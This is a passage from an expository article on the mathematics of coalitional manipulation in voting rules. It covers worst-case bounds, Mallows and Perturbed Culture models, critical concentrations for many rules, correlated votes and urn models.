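Xia starts with a set of allowed distributions over rankings. An imaginary adversary assigns one of them to each voter, choosing the assignment that makes manipulation most likely, and voters then draw their rankings independently. The theorem gives the probability of manipulation under this worst-case assignment. The adversary is separate from the coalition, which acts after the votes are drawn.

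In one of his examples, for the Borda count with three options, the allowed distributions are:

| Rankings | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-3-1 | 1/4 each | 1/12 each |
| 2-1-3, 3-1-2, 3-2-1 | 1/12 each | 1/4 each |

If all voters use the first distribution, option 1 is expected to lead option 2 by one sixth of a point per voter. With a million voters, that lead is about 167,000 points, far more than a thousand manipulators could overcome. If all voters use the second distribution, option 3 is expected to lead option 2 by the same amount. But if half the voters use each distribution, every ranking has an average probability of one sixth and all three options have the same expected score. The adversary chooses this even split, and a coalition of B voters can then succeed with probability of order B/√n.

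The average electorate can therefore be any mixture of the allowed distributions. Xia proved that if one such mixture is uniform, the worst-case probability is Θ(min{B/√n, 1}) for plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting and the other common rules named earlier. If only one distribution is allowed, the adversary has no choice and votes are i.i.d.

This result guarantees that √n voters can manipulate the vote under some assignment of the allowed distributions. Other assignments from the same set may produce a clear favourite, as the example shows, so the result is not evidence that √n voters can manipulate most electorates with varied preferences.

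#### The upper bound and its condition

Xia's upper bound of order B/√n for generalized scoring rules is more useful here, because it holds for every assignment. It extends the similar bound in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* to voters with different distributions and to every coalition size.

The bound requires every ranking to have at least some fixed positive probability for every voter. Suppose instead that 450,000 voters are certain to vote for a, 450,000 for b and 100,000 for c. Then a and b tie in every election, and a single supporter of c who prefers the loser of the tie-break can always change the result. The bound would put that chance at around one in a thousand, because it relies on random variation to separate the top two options, but the votes in this example are fixed.

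Procaccia and Rosenschein used a weaker condition for scoring rules, requiring only that the difference between the points a voter gives any two options has a variance above some fixed constant. Some rankings could therefore have zero probability. Xia regards strict positivity as the main limitation of his model, but notes that many widely used models satisfy it, including the Mallows model.

### The Mallows model

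In the contest, we chose a's advantage by hand. In the Mallows model, the advantage depends on how much voters agree. The model has a central ranking and a dispersion parameter φ, greater than zero and at most one. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2012) defines the probability of a ranking as proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options it orders differently from the central ranking. When φ is one, all rankings are equally likely and the model is impartial culture. As φ falls towards zero, nearly everyone votes for the central ranking.

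With three options and a central ranking of a-b-c, the weights are:

| Ranking | Pairs reversed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | 0 | 1 |
| a-c-b | 1 | φ |
| b-a-c | 1 | φ |
| b-c-a | 2 | φ² |
| c-a-b | 2 | φ² |
| c-b-a | 3 | φ³ |

The rankings that put a first have a total weight of 1 + φ. Those that put b first have a total weight of φ(1 + φ), and those that put c first have φ²(1 + φ). Plurality shares are therefore proportional to 1, φ and φ², and the gap between a and b is (1 − φ)/(1 + φ + φ²) of the electorate.

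The voters who can help b are those with the ranking c-b-a. Their share is φ³ divided by the total of all six weights, which is (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²). With a million voters, this gives:

| φ | Expected shares of a, b and c | Gap between a and b | Voters willing to close it | Typical coalition needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0 | 16.7% | about 500 |
| 0.99 | 33.7%, 33.3%, 33.0% | 0.3% | 16.4% | about 3,400 |
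| 0.9 | 36.9%, 33.2%, 29.9% | 3.7% | 14.2% | about 37,000 |
| 0.8 | 41.0%, 32.8%, 26.2% | 8.2% | 11.7% | about 82,000 |
| 0.7 | 45.7%, 32.0%, 22.4% | 13.7% | 9.2% | none large enough |
| 0.5 | 57.1%, 28.6%, 14.3% | 28.6% | 4.8% | none large enough |

Greater agreement protects a by widening the gap and reducing the number of voters who want to close it. The gap and the share of voters who want to close it are equal when φ³ + φ² = 1, at a φ of about 0.755. Below that, no coalition can elect b, and electing c is already impossible. Option a doesn't have a majority until φ falls below about 0.618, so between these two values a cannot be defeated by a coalition even though most people vote for other options.

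The square-root result applies only when φ is extremely close to one. With a million voters, the expected gap equals one standard deviation when φ is about 0.9975. Even at 0.99, where the three options look almost equally popular, the typical coalition is about seven times as large as under impartial culture.

### Ten manipulators without full information

All these calculations assume the coalition can see everyone else's votes. Lu and colleagues studied manipulators who know only the distribution from which the votes come. Their coalition wants a particular option to win and has to choose its ballots in advance. The researchers drew sample profiles from the distribution and used an integer program to find the set of ballots that made that option win in the most samples.

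In one set of experiments, ten manipulators joined between 100 and 1,000 sincere voters in a Borda election with six options. Sincere votes came from a Mallows model. The figures below are the chances that the manipulators elected their option when it would otherwise have lost:

| φ | Option they wanted, by place in the central ranking | 100 voters | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
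| 0.6 | Second | 46% | 6% | under 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | First | 19% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.8 | Second | 68% | 41% | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.8 | Third | 41% | 7% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Any | 46% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 17% |

The last row follows the square-root rule quite closely. Six times as many voters should reduce the chance by a factor of about 2.4, from 46 to 19 per cent, and the simulated figure is 17 per cent. The chance falls much faster when one option is favoured.

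At φ = 0.8, the favourite's expected lead over the second option is about 0.25 Borda points per voter, or 50 points with 200 voters. A manipulator who ranks the second option first and the favourite last gives the second option a net gain of five points, so ten manipulators can cancel that lead. With 600 voters the expected lead is 150 points, and ten manipulators can succeed only if the actual lead is much smaller. Cancelling the expected lead takes about one manipulator for every 20 sincere voters, whatever the size of the electorate.

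With 100 voters, however, manipulation in favour of the second option is more likely at φ = 0.8 than under impartial culture. The favoured option's expected lead is only 25 points, and the coalition has one main rival to push down. Under impartial culture, any of five rivals might be ahead, and each ballot can put only one of them last.

Lu and colleagues concluded that manipulation can be quite likely with far fewer manipulators than the square-root results suggest. Those results only describe how the coalition must grow with the electorate, so the figures don't contradict them. With 200 voters, √n is about 14, so ten manipulators are near the threshold, where success is neither negligible nor certain. The experiments stop at 1,000 voters, so they cannot show that ten people would matter in a much larger electorate.

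The other set of experiments used ballots from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 Irish election, which had nine candidates. Lu and colleagues fitted a mixture of three Mallows models to 3,000 ballots, used it to choose the manipulators' votes, and tested those votes on electorates drawn from the 3,800 ballots that ranked every candidate. Ten manipulators had a high chance of electing the candidate whose average rank in the model was first or second, and a much lower chance of electing the fifth. The chances again fell as the number of voters grew. The rankings were real, but the voters in each test electorate were independent because their ballots were sampled at random.

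Successful manipulation only slightly lowered the winner's Borda score among sincere voters, which is how Lu and colleagues measured the damage. The largest average loss was about 4 per cent in the Mallows experiments and just over 3 per cent in the Irish ones, both with only 100 sincere voters. The losses were small because a small coalition can only elect an option that was already close to winning. For a scoring rule, the loss cannot exceed the number of manipulators times the difference in points between first and last place. Lu and colleagues accept that the probability of manipulation is the right measure for anyone who cares only about whether the sincere winner takes office.

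## How much agreement makes a voting rule safe from coalitions of any size

In the Mallows model, plurality becomes safe from every coalition once voters agree enough. The amount of agreement needed varies by rule. Durand worked it out for twenty voting rules in a simpler model, Perturbed Culture, which he took from a 1967 paper by Williamson and Sargent. In this model, each voter adopts a reference ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise, so a higher θ means more agreement. A rule's critical concentration is the value of θ above which the rule is almost surely safe in a large electorate.

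### The calculation for plurality

Suppose there are m options and the reference ranking puts a first. Everyone with the reference ranking votes for a, and so does, on average, one in m of the random voters. The expected vote share of a is therefore θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Some coalition can elect b if the voters who prefer b to a outnumber those who vote for a. Nobody with the reference ranking prefers b, but half of the random voters do, so the condition is

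(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Multiplying both sides by 2m and collecting the terms in θ gives θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2). The same condition applies to every other rival, because half of the random voters prefer any given rival to a.

With three options, the critical concentration is 1/7, or about 0.143. At θ = 0.1, a's expected vote share is 40 per cent, but 45 per cent of voters prefer b to a and can elect b by all voting for it. At θ = 0.2, a's expected share is 46.7 per cent and only 40 per cent prefer b, so a is safe even though most voters choose another option. The critical concentration rises to 0.2 with four options and approaches one third as more are added, because extra options reduce a's share of first places but not the share of voters who prefer b to a.

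### Why the transition is sharp

These are expected shares, but by the law of large numbers the actual shares in a large election are almost always close to them. If a coalition has votes to spare at the expected shares, it also has enough votes at any shares sufficiently close to them. As the number of voters grows, the probability that some coalition can succeed therefore tends to one below the critical concentration and, by the same argument, to zero above it.

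In his 2025 paper, Durand shows that this convergence is exponentially fast. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent terms is far from its expected value. The chance that at least one ranking's share is off by ε or more is at most 2m!·e^(−2ε²n). The error that the result can tolerate is proportional to d, the distance between θ and the critical concentration, so the chance of an exception shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Ad²n), where A is a constant that depends on the rule and the number of options.

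The normal curve better shows how wide the transition is. With three options and 1,000 voters, the chance that a coalition can succeed falls from over 97 per cent to under 5 per cent as θ rises from about 0.09 to 0.19. With a million voters, the same fall happens as θ rises from about 0.141 to 0.145.

Durand's simulations suggest that at exactly the critical concentration, the chance of manipulation settles below one, at a level that rises with the number of options. He does not prove this. For three options, the normal curve gives a level of about 59 per cent. This is above one half because the coalition has two rivals to choose from, and either may be electable.

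### How large the coalition has to be

Durand doesn't calculate coalition sizes, but for plurality they can be derived from the same shares. The random voters split evenly among the options, so a's expected lead over any rival b is θn, all of it from the reference voters. Each recruit who switches to b from a third option closes the gap by one vote, so the coalition needs about θn members. The voters who prefer b to a but don't already vote for b make up (1 − θ)(1/2 − 1/m) of the electorate. Setting this share equal to θ gives the critical concentration again.

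With three options and a million voters, the numbers are:

| θ | Expected share of a | Coalition needed | Voters who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | about 500 | 167,000 |
| 0.01 | 34.0% | about 10,000 | 165,000 |
| 0.05 | 36.7% | about 50,000 | 158,000 |
| 0.1 | 40.0% | about 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.14 | 42.7% | about 140,000 | 143,000 |
| 0.15 | 43.3% | none large enough | 142,000 |

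At θ = 0 the model is impartial culture, and the coalition needed to manipulate the vote is of order √n, as Xia proved for the common rules. The expected lead begins to exceed random variation when θ is around 1/√n, which is 0.001 here. From there the coalition needed grows in proportion to θ until it reaches about a seventh of the electorate. Above the critical concentration, no coalition is large enough to manipulate the vote.

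Durand puts no limit on coalition size, so an election just below the critical concentration counts as manipulable even though about 140,000 people would have to cast the same insincere ballot.

### Why instant-runoff voting needs almost no agreement

Under instant-runoff voting, b can win only if a is eliminated in some round. Suppose k options remain in that round, including a and b. Voters who like a best among those k prefer a to b, so they have no reason to join the coalition. So a keeps all of its sincere support, which is expected to be θ + (1 − θ)/k of the vote. Whenever θ is above zero, this is more than the average share of 1/k, so some other option must have less support than a and is eliminated instead. The critical concentration of instant-runoff voting is therefore zero for any number of options.

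Durand calls an option a Super Condorcet Winner if it gets more than an average share of first places within every set of two or more options that includes it. This means it must beat each rival head-to-head, be the favourite of more than a third of voters among any three options that include it, and so on. If such an option exists, instant-runoff voting elects it and no coalition can prevent this. Some profiles without a Super Condorcet Winner are also safe.

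The 45–45–10 contest shows how weak the condition is. Suppose slightly more than half of the voters prefer a to b. About 90 per cent prefer a to c, and about 45 per cent like a best of the three, so a is a Super Condorcet Winner. If a narrow majority prefers b to a instead, b is one. In either case, no coalition of any size can manipulate the contest under instant-runoff voting, even though a and b have equal shares of first preferences. Deserting c gives its supporters more influence under plurality but not under instant-runoff voting, which transfers their votes to a or b anyway.

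Impartial culture is different because all the options are evenly matched, so the winner may have barely more than an average share in some rounds, or less. In a finite electorate, θ therefore has to be large enough to stand out from random variation. The hardest condition to meet is the head-to-head one, where a expects (1 + θ)/2 of the vote. At θ = 3/√n, that is three standard deviations above one half. This θ is about 0.003 with a million voters, but nearly 0.1 with a thousand. With a million voters, as θ rises from 0 to about 0.003, instant-runoff voting goes from being open to manipulation by a coalition of order √n to being safe from coalitions of any size. Under plurality, the coalition needed equals θn over a much wider range of θ.

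Instant-runoff voting has other faults. It may not elect the Condorcet winner, and an option can lose because some voters move it up their ballots. Durand (2026) therefore asks which of the other rules best resist manipulation.

### Rules that elect Condorcet winners

Maximin elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is best. Suppose a coalition wants to replace the winner, a, with b. Its members already rank b above a, so they cannot improve b's result against a, but they can rank a last to worsen its result against a third option, c. Then only the voters who prefer a to both b and c still rank a above c. If these voters outnumber those who prefer b to a, the coalition cannot elect b. If this holds for every choice of b and c, and a also beats every rival head-to-head, then a is what Durand calls a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner.

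In Perturbed Culture, everyone with the reference ranking prefers a to both b and c, and so does a third of the random voters. The condition is therefore

θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2,

which means that θ must be above 1/7. The total number of options doesn't matter. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Young's rule have the same critical concentration. Young's rule elects the option that needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner.

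A stronger condition protects every rule that elects Condorcet winners. If, for every pair of other options *b* and *c*, more than half of all voters prefer *a* to both, no coalition can make *a* appear to lose to another option. Durand and colleagues had earlier named such an option a Resistant Condorcet Winner. In a large electorate, one almost certainly exists when θ + (1 − θ)/3 exceeds 1/2, which is equivalent to θ exceeding 1/4. The critical concentration of any rule that elects Condorcet winners is therefore at most 1/4.

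Leaving aside elections with very few options, Black's, Copeland's and Slater's rules do as badly as that limit allows. Black's rule uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule counts head-to-head victories, and Slater's finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest majority results. The last two rules ignore the size of each majority, so a narrow defeat the coalition has manufactured counts as much as a sincere landslide.

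Under the rules of Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny and Dodgson, the sizes of the defeats matter and add up. Baldwin's rule, for example, repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda score. Kemeny's finds the ranking that disagrees least with all the ballots, and Dodgson's counts the swaps of neighbouring options needed to produce a Condorcet winner. In a head-to-head against b, a's expected vote is θ/2 of the electorate above one half. When θ is below 1/4, the coalition can push a below one half against each of the other m − 2 options, by (1 − 4θ)/6 of the electorate. The attempt fails if a's surplus against b exceeds the total of these shortfalls:

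θ/2 > (m − 2)(1 − 4θ)/6.

This simplifies to θ > (m − 2)/(4m − 5). Durand calls an option that passes the general version of this test a Set-Safe Condorcet Winner. The critical concentration is 1/7 with three options and rises towards 1/4 as options are added, because the coalition has more defeats to add together.

Every Resistant Condorcet Winner is also Set-Safe, and every Set-Safe Condorcet Winner is also Pair-Safe. A Super Condorcet Winner need not be any of these. Suppose five voters rank B-A-C, four rank A-C-B and two rank C-A-B. A is a Super Condorcet Winner, but only four voters prefer A to both B and C, while five prefer B to A, so A isn't Pair-Safe. Maximin is still safe in this profile.

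### The critical concentrations compared

Durand proved that each rule in the table is almost surely manipulable by a coalition below its critical concentration and almost surely safe above it. A higher critical concentration means voters must agree more before the rule is safe.

| Rules | Critical concentration | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
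| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Plurality with runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 0.091 | 0.149 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.143 | 0.200 | 0.229 |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | see below | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.143 | 0.231 | 0.286 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.310 |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.444 |
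| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.727 |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Coombs's rule works like instant-runoff voting but in each round removes the option with the most last places, while Kim–Roush removes every option with more last places than average. Bucklin's rule counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some option has a majority.

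With three options, Black's rule keeps the value 1/4, but the values for Slater's and Copeland's rules can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, depending on how they break ties. A coalition can create a cycle in which each option wins one comparison, and the tie-break then decides the winner. Copeland's rule has the same problem with four options. In one version, it is safe in large electorates with an odd number of voters but not in those with an even number, so it has no critical concentration. With two options, every rule in the table is the same as plurality, and nobody can manipulate it.

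How the rules rank depends on the number of options. Plurality and Maximin need the same amount of agreement with three options, but plurality needs twice as much as Maximin with ten. Plurality with runoff is identical to instant-runoff voting when there are three options. Its advantage over Maximin shrinks as options are added, and with nine options the two need the same amount of agreement.

One voting rule can have a higher critical concentration than another and still need a coalition about as large. With three options, a's expected lead over b under the Borda count is θn points, and each useful recruit can reduce it by one point, so the coalition needs about θn members, as it does under plurality. Under Borda, the useful recruits are the third of random voters who rank the options b-a-c or c-b-a. Under plurality, only those who rank them c-b-a can help. Borda therefore remains manipulable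 up to a θ of 1/4, but near that point the coalition must include almost a quarter of the electorate.

Veto is vulnerable to much smaller coalitions. Everyone with the reference ranking vetoes the bottom option, so the others receive equal numbers of vetoes on average. Suppose there are three options and a million voters, and θ is 0.5, so that half the electorate shares the ranking a-b-c. On average, a and b each receive about 167,000 vetoes, and the gap between them is only about 460. A coalition of about that size can close the gap by vetoing the leader instead of c. The coalition needed is therefore still of order √n, at a level of agreement where most other rules are safe from coalitions of any size.

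A little agreement makes veto easier for coalitions to manipulate than no agreement. Under impartial culture, the chance that some coalition can succeed tends to a number below one, while for any θ strictly between zero and one it tends to one. With three options, this happens because manipulators who veto the leader have to stop vetoing the third option, which may then win. This risk disappears once the reference voters have ruled that option out.

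### Tests on film ratings and real elections

Durand tested these predictions on two collections of profiles, each with between three and eleven options:

| Source | Base profiles | Profiles after adding random noise | Voters per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix users' film ratings | 2,243 | 11,215 | 1,000 to 91,880 |
| Political elections collected by FairVote | 162 | 10,044 | 1,560 to 299,107 |

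The noise breaks ties between films with equal ratings and fills in the missing places on incomplete ballots. It produces five versions of each Netflix profile and 62 of each election. Versions of the same election share all the preferences that voters stated, so the election data are closer to 162 independent tests than to 10,000.

The results for instant-runoff voting were close to the theory. Durand's 2025 paper found a Super Condorcet Winner in 94 per cent of the Netflix profiles and 96 per cent of the FairVote profiles. Profiles with such a winner made up 98 per cent of the Netflix profiles in which instant-runoff voting was safe, and over 99 per cent of the FairVote ones.

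For the 2026 paper, Durand used a program that tries to prove, for each profile and rule, either that some coalition can succeed or that none can. It left about 5 per cent of profiles undecided for Dodgson's rule and very few for most others. Among profiles with at least five options, the shares manipulable under Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young were within half a percentage point of each other. The same was true of Baldwin, Nanson and Kemeny. Black, Slater and Copeland differed by at most one point on the Netflix data and by one to four points on the FairVote data.

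With five options, the predicted order of the rules closely matched the observed order in both collections, although the FairVote elections were much less manipulable overall. Changes with the number of options also followed the theory. On the Netflix data, plurality with runoff became more exposed to manipulation than Maximin between seven and eight options, slightly earlier than the predicted nine.

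Durand made these predictions without estimating θ for any electorate. If every election had the same θ, each rule would be manipulable in nearly all large elections or in almost none, but he observed neither. Real elections differ in how strong their leading option is. A rule with a higher critical concentration needs a stronger leader to be safe, so it is manipulable more often in any mixed collection of elections. The model can therefore rank the rules correctly without predicting how often each one is manipulable.

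Four rules fitted less well:

- Coombs was consistently more manipulable than predicted.
- Bucklin did worse than predicted with three options and better with more.
- Veto and Kim–Roush had almost identical rates, although their critical concentrations differ. With few options, both were less exposed than predicted relative to other rules.

Durand attributes these misfits to how the model treats lower places on the ballot. The reference ranking gives extra last places only to the bottom option, so option a gets as many last places as any option in the middle. It also gives extra second places to the second option, which affects Bucklin. In a Mallows model, support would tail off more gradually. Random completion of short ballots may also have affected the FairVote results for rules that depend on last places.

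Durand expects other models with one favoured ranking to produce a similar order, and his preliminary work with the Mallows model supports this for instant-runoff voting. The tests are therefore good evidence that a rule's exposure to manipulation depends on the strength of the leading option, but much weaker evidence for Perturbed Culture's particular way of generating votes.

### One favoured ranking and independent voters

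Perturbed Culture cannot produce the 45–45–10 contest. It gives every option except option *a* the same expected number of first places, so there can't be a strong runner-up and a weak third option. A single θ also cannot describe an electorate with two large groups that each agree internally but disagree with each other. Durand's method of checking the expected profile still works in such cases, but the critical concentrations in the table don't apply.

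The formulas for these concentrations depend only on expected shares. Independence is needed for the law of large numbers to keep the actual shares close to the expected ones. Suppose instead that an event before the vote affects everyone, so that θ is 0.1 in half of all elections and 0.2 in the other half. The average, 0.15, is above plurality's critical concentration for three options, yet some coalition can succeed in about half of these elections, no matter how many people vote.

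## Votes that swing together: urn models and uncertain vote shares

A debate, a scandal or a change in the economy can move hundreds of thousands of voters in the same direction. In the 45–45–10 contest with independent votes, a coalition of a thousand voters can change the result in 71 per cent of elections. If a shared swing typically moves the split between a and b by five percentage points, the same coalition can change the result in less than 1 per cent of elections.

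### A random split between the two leading options

Suppose 900,000 of the million voters choose between a and b, and let s be the share of them who choose a. This share now varies at random from one election to the next, with density f. The probability that s falls in a narrow interval is the interval's width times the height of f there. Option a's lead is 0.9n(2s − 1) votes, so a split of 51 to 49 gives it a lead of 18,000.

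A coalition of B voters who rank c first and the runner-up second can succeed if the lead, in either direction, is smaller than B. This means that s must lie within B/(1.8n) of one half. The interval is B/(0.9n) wide in total, so the chance of success is about

f(½) · B/(0.9n).

If every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, f is 1 everywhere. If s follows a bell curve centred on one half with a standard deviation of 0.05, f(½) is about 8. With a million voters, this gives:

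| Coalition size | Independent votes | Bell-curve swing | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.9% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 42% | 5.6% |

In the last row, the coalition includes every available recruit. No coalition can succeed in the other 58 per cent of elections with a bell-curve swing, or in the other 94 per cent with a uniform split.

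The chance of success is proportional to B and, for a fixed B, falls like 1/n, so the coalition threshold is proportional to n. With the bell-curve swing, a coalition needs about 11,300 members for a 10 per cent chance in an electorate of a million, and about 1.13 million in an electorate of 100 million. A coalition of √n members has a 0.9 per cent chance in the smaller electorate and a 0.09 per cent chance in the larger one.

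After the swing, voters' individual choices add random variation of about 949 votes to the lead, compared with a standard deviation of 90,000 from the swing alone. The variation from individual choices brings some elections within the coalition's reach and takes others out of it, in almost equal numbers, because f hardly changes over a range of a few thousand votes. The formula therefore needs no correction for it.

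The density can describe real variation between elections or an organiser's uncertainty about the coming one. If the organiser knew the exact value of s from a perfect poll, the remaining variation would be independent and the earlier calculations would apply. With the bell-curve swing, the poll would show an expected lead below 949 votes in only about 0.8 per cent of elections, and in those a coalition of about a thousand would still be the right size.

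### The chance that one vote is decisive

The same reasoning applies to a single voter in a majority vote between two options. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote under the Majority Rule* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) compares two models with N voters. Under impartial culture, the chance that one vote is decisive is about 0.8/√N, or 1 in 1,250 with a million voters. Under impartial anonymous culture, all voters have the same probability of choosing the first option, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. The chance that one vote is decisive is then exactly 1/N, or 1 in a million with the same number of voters.

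When N is odd, the second result follows because the number of the other N − 1 voters who choose the first option is equally likely to be any of the N values from 0 to N − 1, and only one of those values is a tie. The Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power is based on impartial culture, and the Shapley–Shubik index is based on impartial anonymous culture.

Le Breton and colleagues credit the second model to several groups who developed it independently, including Good and Mayer in 1975 and Chamberlain and Rothschild in 1981. Both pairs also allowed the shared probability to have a non-uniform distribution. If that distribution has density f, the chance that one vote is decisive is about f(½)/N. The shared probability must fall within about 1/√N of one half, which has a chance of order 1/√N. The individual choices must then tie exactly, which also has a chance of order 1/√N, so the product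 is of order 1/N.

According to Le Breton and colleagues, Chamberlain and Rothschild also pointed out that predictions under the shared-probability model do not jump when the expected result is close to a tie. Independent voting does produce such a jump, even between probabilities too close for anyone to tell apart in a real electorate. If a million voters each choose the first option with probability exactly 0.5, one vote is decisive in about 1 in 1,250 elections. If the probability is 0.51, the chance is about 10⁻⁹⁰.

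A coalition of 1,000 faces the same jump. The table compares independent votes with a bell-curve swing that has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the expected split:

| Expected shares of a, b and c | Independent votes | Shared swing |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45 and 10% | 71% | 0.89% |
| 45.5, 44.5 and 10% | about 1 in 10²¹ | 0.88% |
| 49, 41 and 10% | practically zero | 0.60% |

A shared swing makes manipulation less likely in a balanced contest and more likely in one with a favourite. The swing sometimes erases even an eight-point advantage before the vote, leaving the contest close enough for a small group to change the result.

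In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a lower limit for the chance that one vote is decisive. The limit depends only on the number of voters and the underdog's probability of winning, and it assumes only that the distribution of vote shares has a single peak. Suppose the underdog wins with probability p. Its winning vote shares cover half the range from 0 to 100 per cent, so the average density over them is 2p. If the peak is on the favourite's side, the density can only fall between an even split and the underdog's largest victory, so the density at an even split, f(½), is at least 2p. If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same argument applied to the favourite gives a higher limit.

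If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning, the probability that one vote is decisive is therefore at least 1/(5n). In the contest, a coalition of 1,000 then has at least a 0.02 per cent chance of being decisive. This lower bound is cautious, since a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the same underdog gives about 0.4 per cent. The bound fails for distributions with two peaks, which can have very little density between them.

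### How little correlation is enough

As before, count each vote for a as +1 and each vote for b as −1. If both are equally likely, each value has a variance of one. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of these votes. The variance of the sum of n votes is the sum of the n variances plus a term of size ρ for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters:

n + n(n − 1)ρ = n[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is one when votes are independent. It reaches two when ρ is about 1/n, and for larger ρ the shared movement contributes more to the lead than the individual choices combined. When ρ is much larger than 1/n, the typical lead is about n√ρ, which is proportional to n.

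For a shared split with a standard deviation of σ around one half, ρ is 4σ². The bell-curve swing with σ = 0.05 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.01. Applying the formula to the 900,000 voters who choose between a and b gives these results for bell-curve swings:

| ρ | Standard deviation of a's share, in percentage points | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that 1,000 voters can succeed |
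|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 949 | 71% |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 1,310 | 56% |
| 0.00001 | 0.16 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 9,050 | 8.8% |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 28,500 | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 90,000 | 0.9% |

At ρ = 0.001, two voters chosen at random from the 900,000 agree 50.05 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. This correlation makes the typical lead thirty times as large as in an independent electorate and reduces the coalition's chance from 71 to 2.8 per cent.

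We need the results of many elections to detect this correlation, because all the voters in a single election experienced the same swing. A result of 51 to 49, for example, is equally consistent with a fixed advantage for a and with a balanced contest that happened to swing towards a.

Under the formula for near ties, the only feature of f that affects a small coalition's chance is its height at one half. Two swings with the same standard deviation can therefore give the coalition very different chances if their distributions have different shapes. The figures in the table are for bell curves.

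### Drawing votes from an urn

A contest with three or more options needs a random share for every ranking. The usual way to generate such shares is the Pólya–Eggenberger urn. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, adopted it because votes are often correlated in real life, whereas theoretical results often assume that they are not. The model works as follows:

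1. Put one copy of each of the m! possible rankings into an urn.
2. The first voter draws a ranking at random and votes for it.
3. Put that ranking back, together with r extra copies of it.
4. The next voter draws from the fuller urn, and the process continues until all n voters have drawn.

Impartial culture is the case where r is zero, and impartial anonymous culture is the case where r is one. With two options and three voters, the two models give these probabilities:

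| Votes for the first option | No extra copies | One extra copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With one extra copy, the chance that all three voters choose the first option is ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or 1/4. The chance that only the first two voters choose it is ½ × ⅔ × ¼, or 1/12. The other two orders with two votes for the first option are equally likely, so the chance of exactly two votes is also 1/4. By symmetry, the chances of one vote and of no votes are 1/4 each, so all four tallies are equally likely.

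The order of the votes doesn't affect their probability in the urn model. We get the same probabilities if we first draw a random share for each ranking and then let every voter choose independently according to those shares. The model can therefore describe votes that swing together because they depend on the same shares, even if later voters don't imitate earlier ones.

In a large electorate, the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Its density is proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power 1/r − 1. When r is one, the power is zero, so every combination of shares is equally likely. As r grows, combinations in which a few rankings account for most of the votes become more likely.

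In this model, the correlation between two voters is r/(m! + r), which is also the chance that the second voter draws one of the extra copies of the first voter's ranking. With one extra copy (r = 1), the correlation is 1/3 for two options, as Le Breton and colleagues also found, and 1/7 for three. The correlation does not shrink as the electorate grows, so in a large electorate even one extra copy makes it far larger than the crossover value of 1/n.

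For plurality with three options and a million voters, the Dirichlet distribution gives the chance of a close result at different levels of correlation:

| Extra copies, r | Correlation | Chance that the winner leads by less than 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.31% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.09% |

Adding one copy accounts for almost all of the change. A coalition of 1,000 succeeds slightly less often than the last row suggests, because strong correlation can leave very few voters who rank the third-placed option first and the runner-up second.

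### Slinko's bound for impartial anonymous culture

The formula for near ties applies when we know which options are close. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances to Influence an Election* proves that, under impartial anonymous culture, the share of tallies in which some coalition of k voters can change the winner is at most Dk/n, where D depends on the rule and the number of options but not on k or n. This bound holds for every scoring rule and for rules that eliminate options in stages by score, such as instant-runoff voting, Coombs and Nanson.

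The proof works with tallies, where a tally is a list of how many voters hold each ranking:

1. As in Slinko's proof for impartial culture, k voters can change the winner only if two options have scores within 2kw of each other, where w is the number of points for first place. With whole-number points, this leaves 4kw + 1 possible differences for each pair of options.
2. Each of these differences is a linear equation in the numbers of voters with each ranking. Under plurality, for example, a leads b by seven votes if the number of ballots with a first minus the number with b first is seven.
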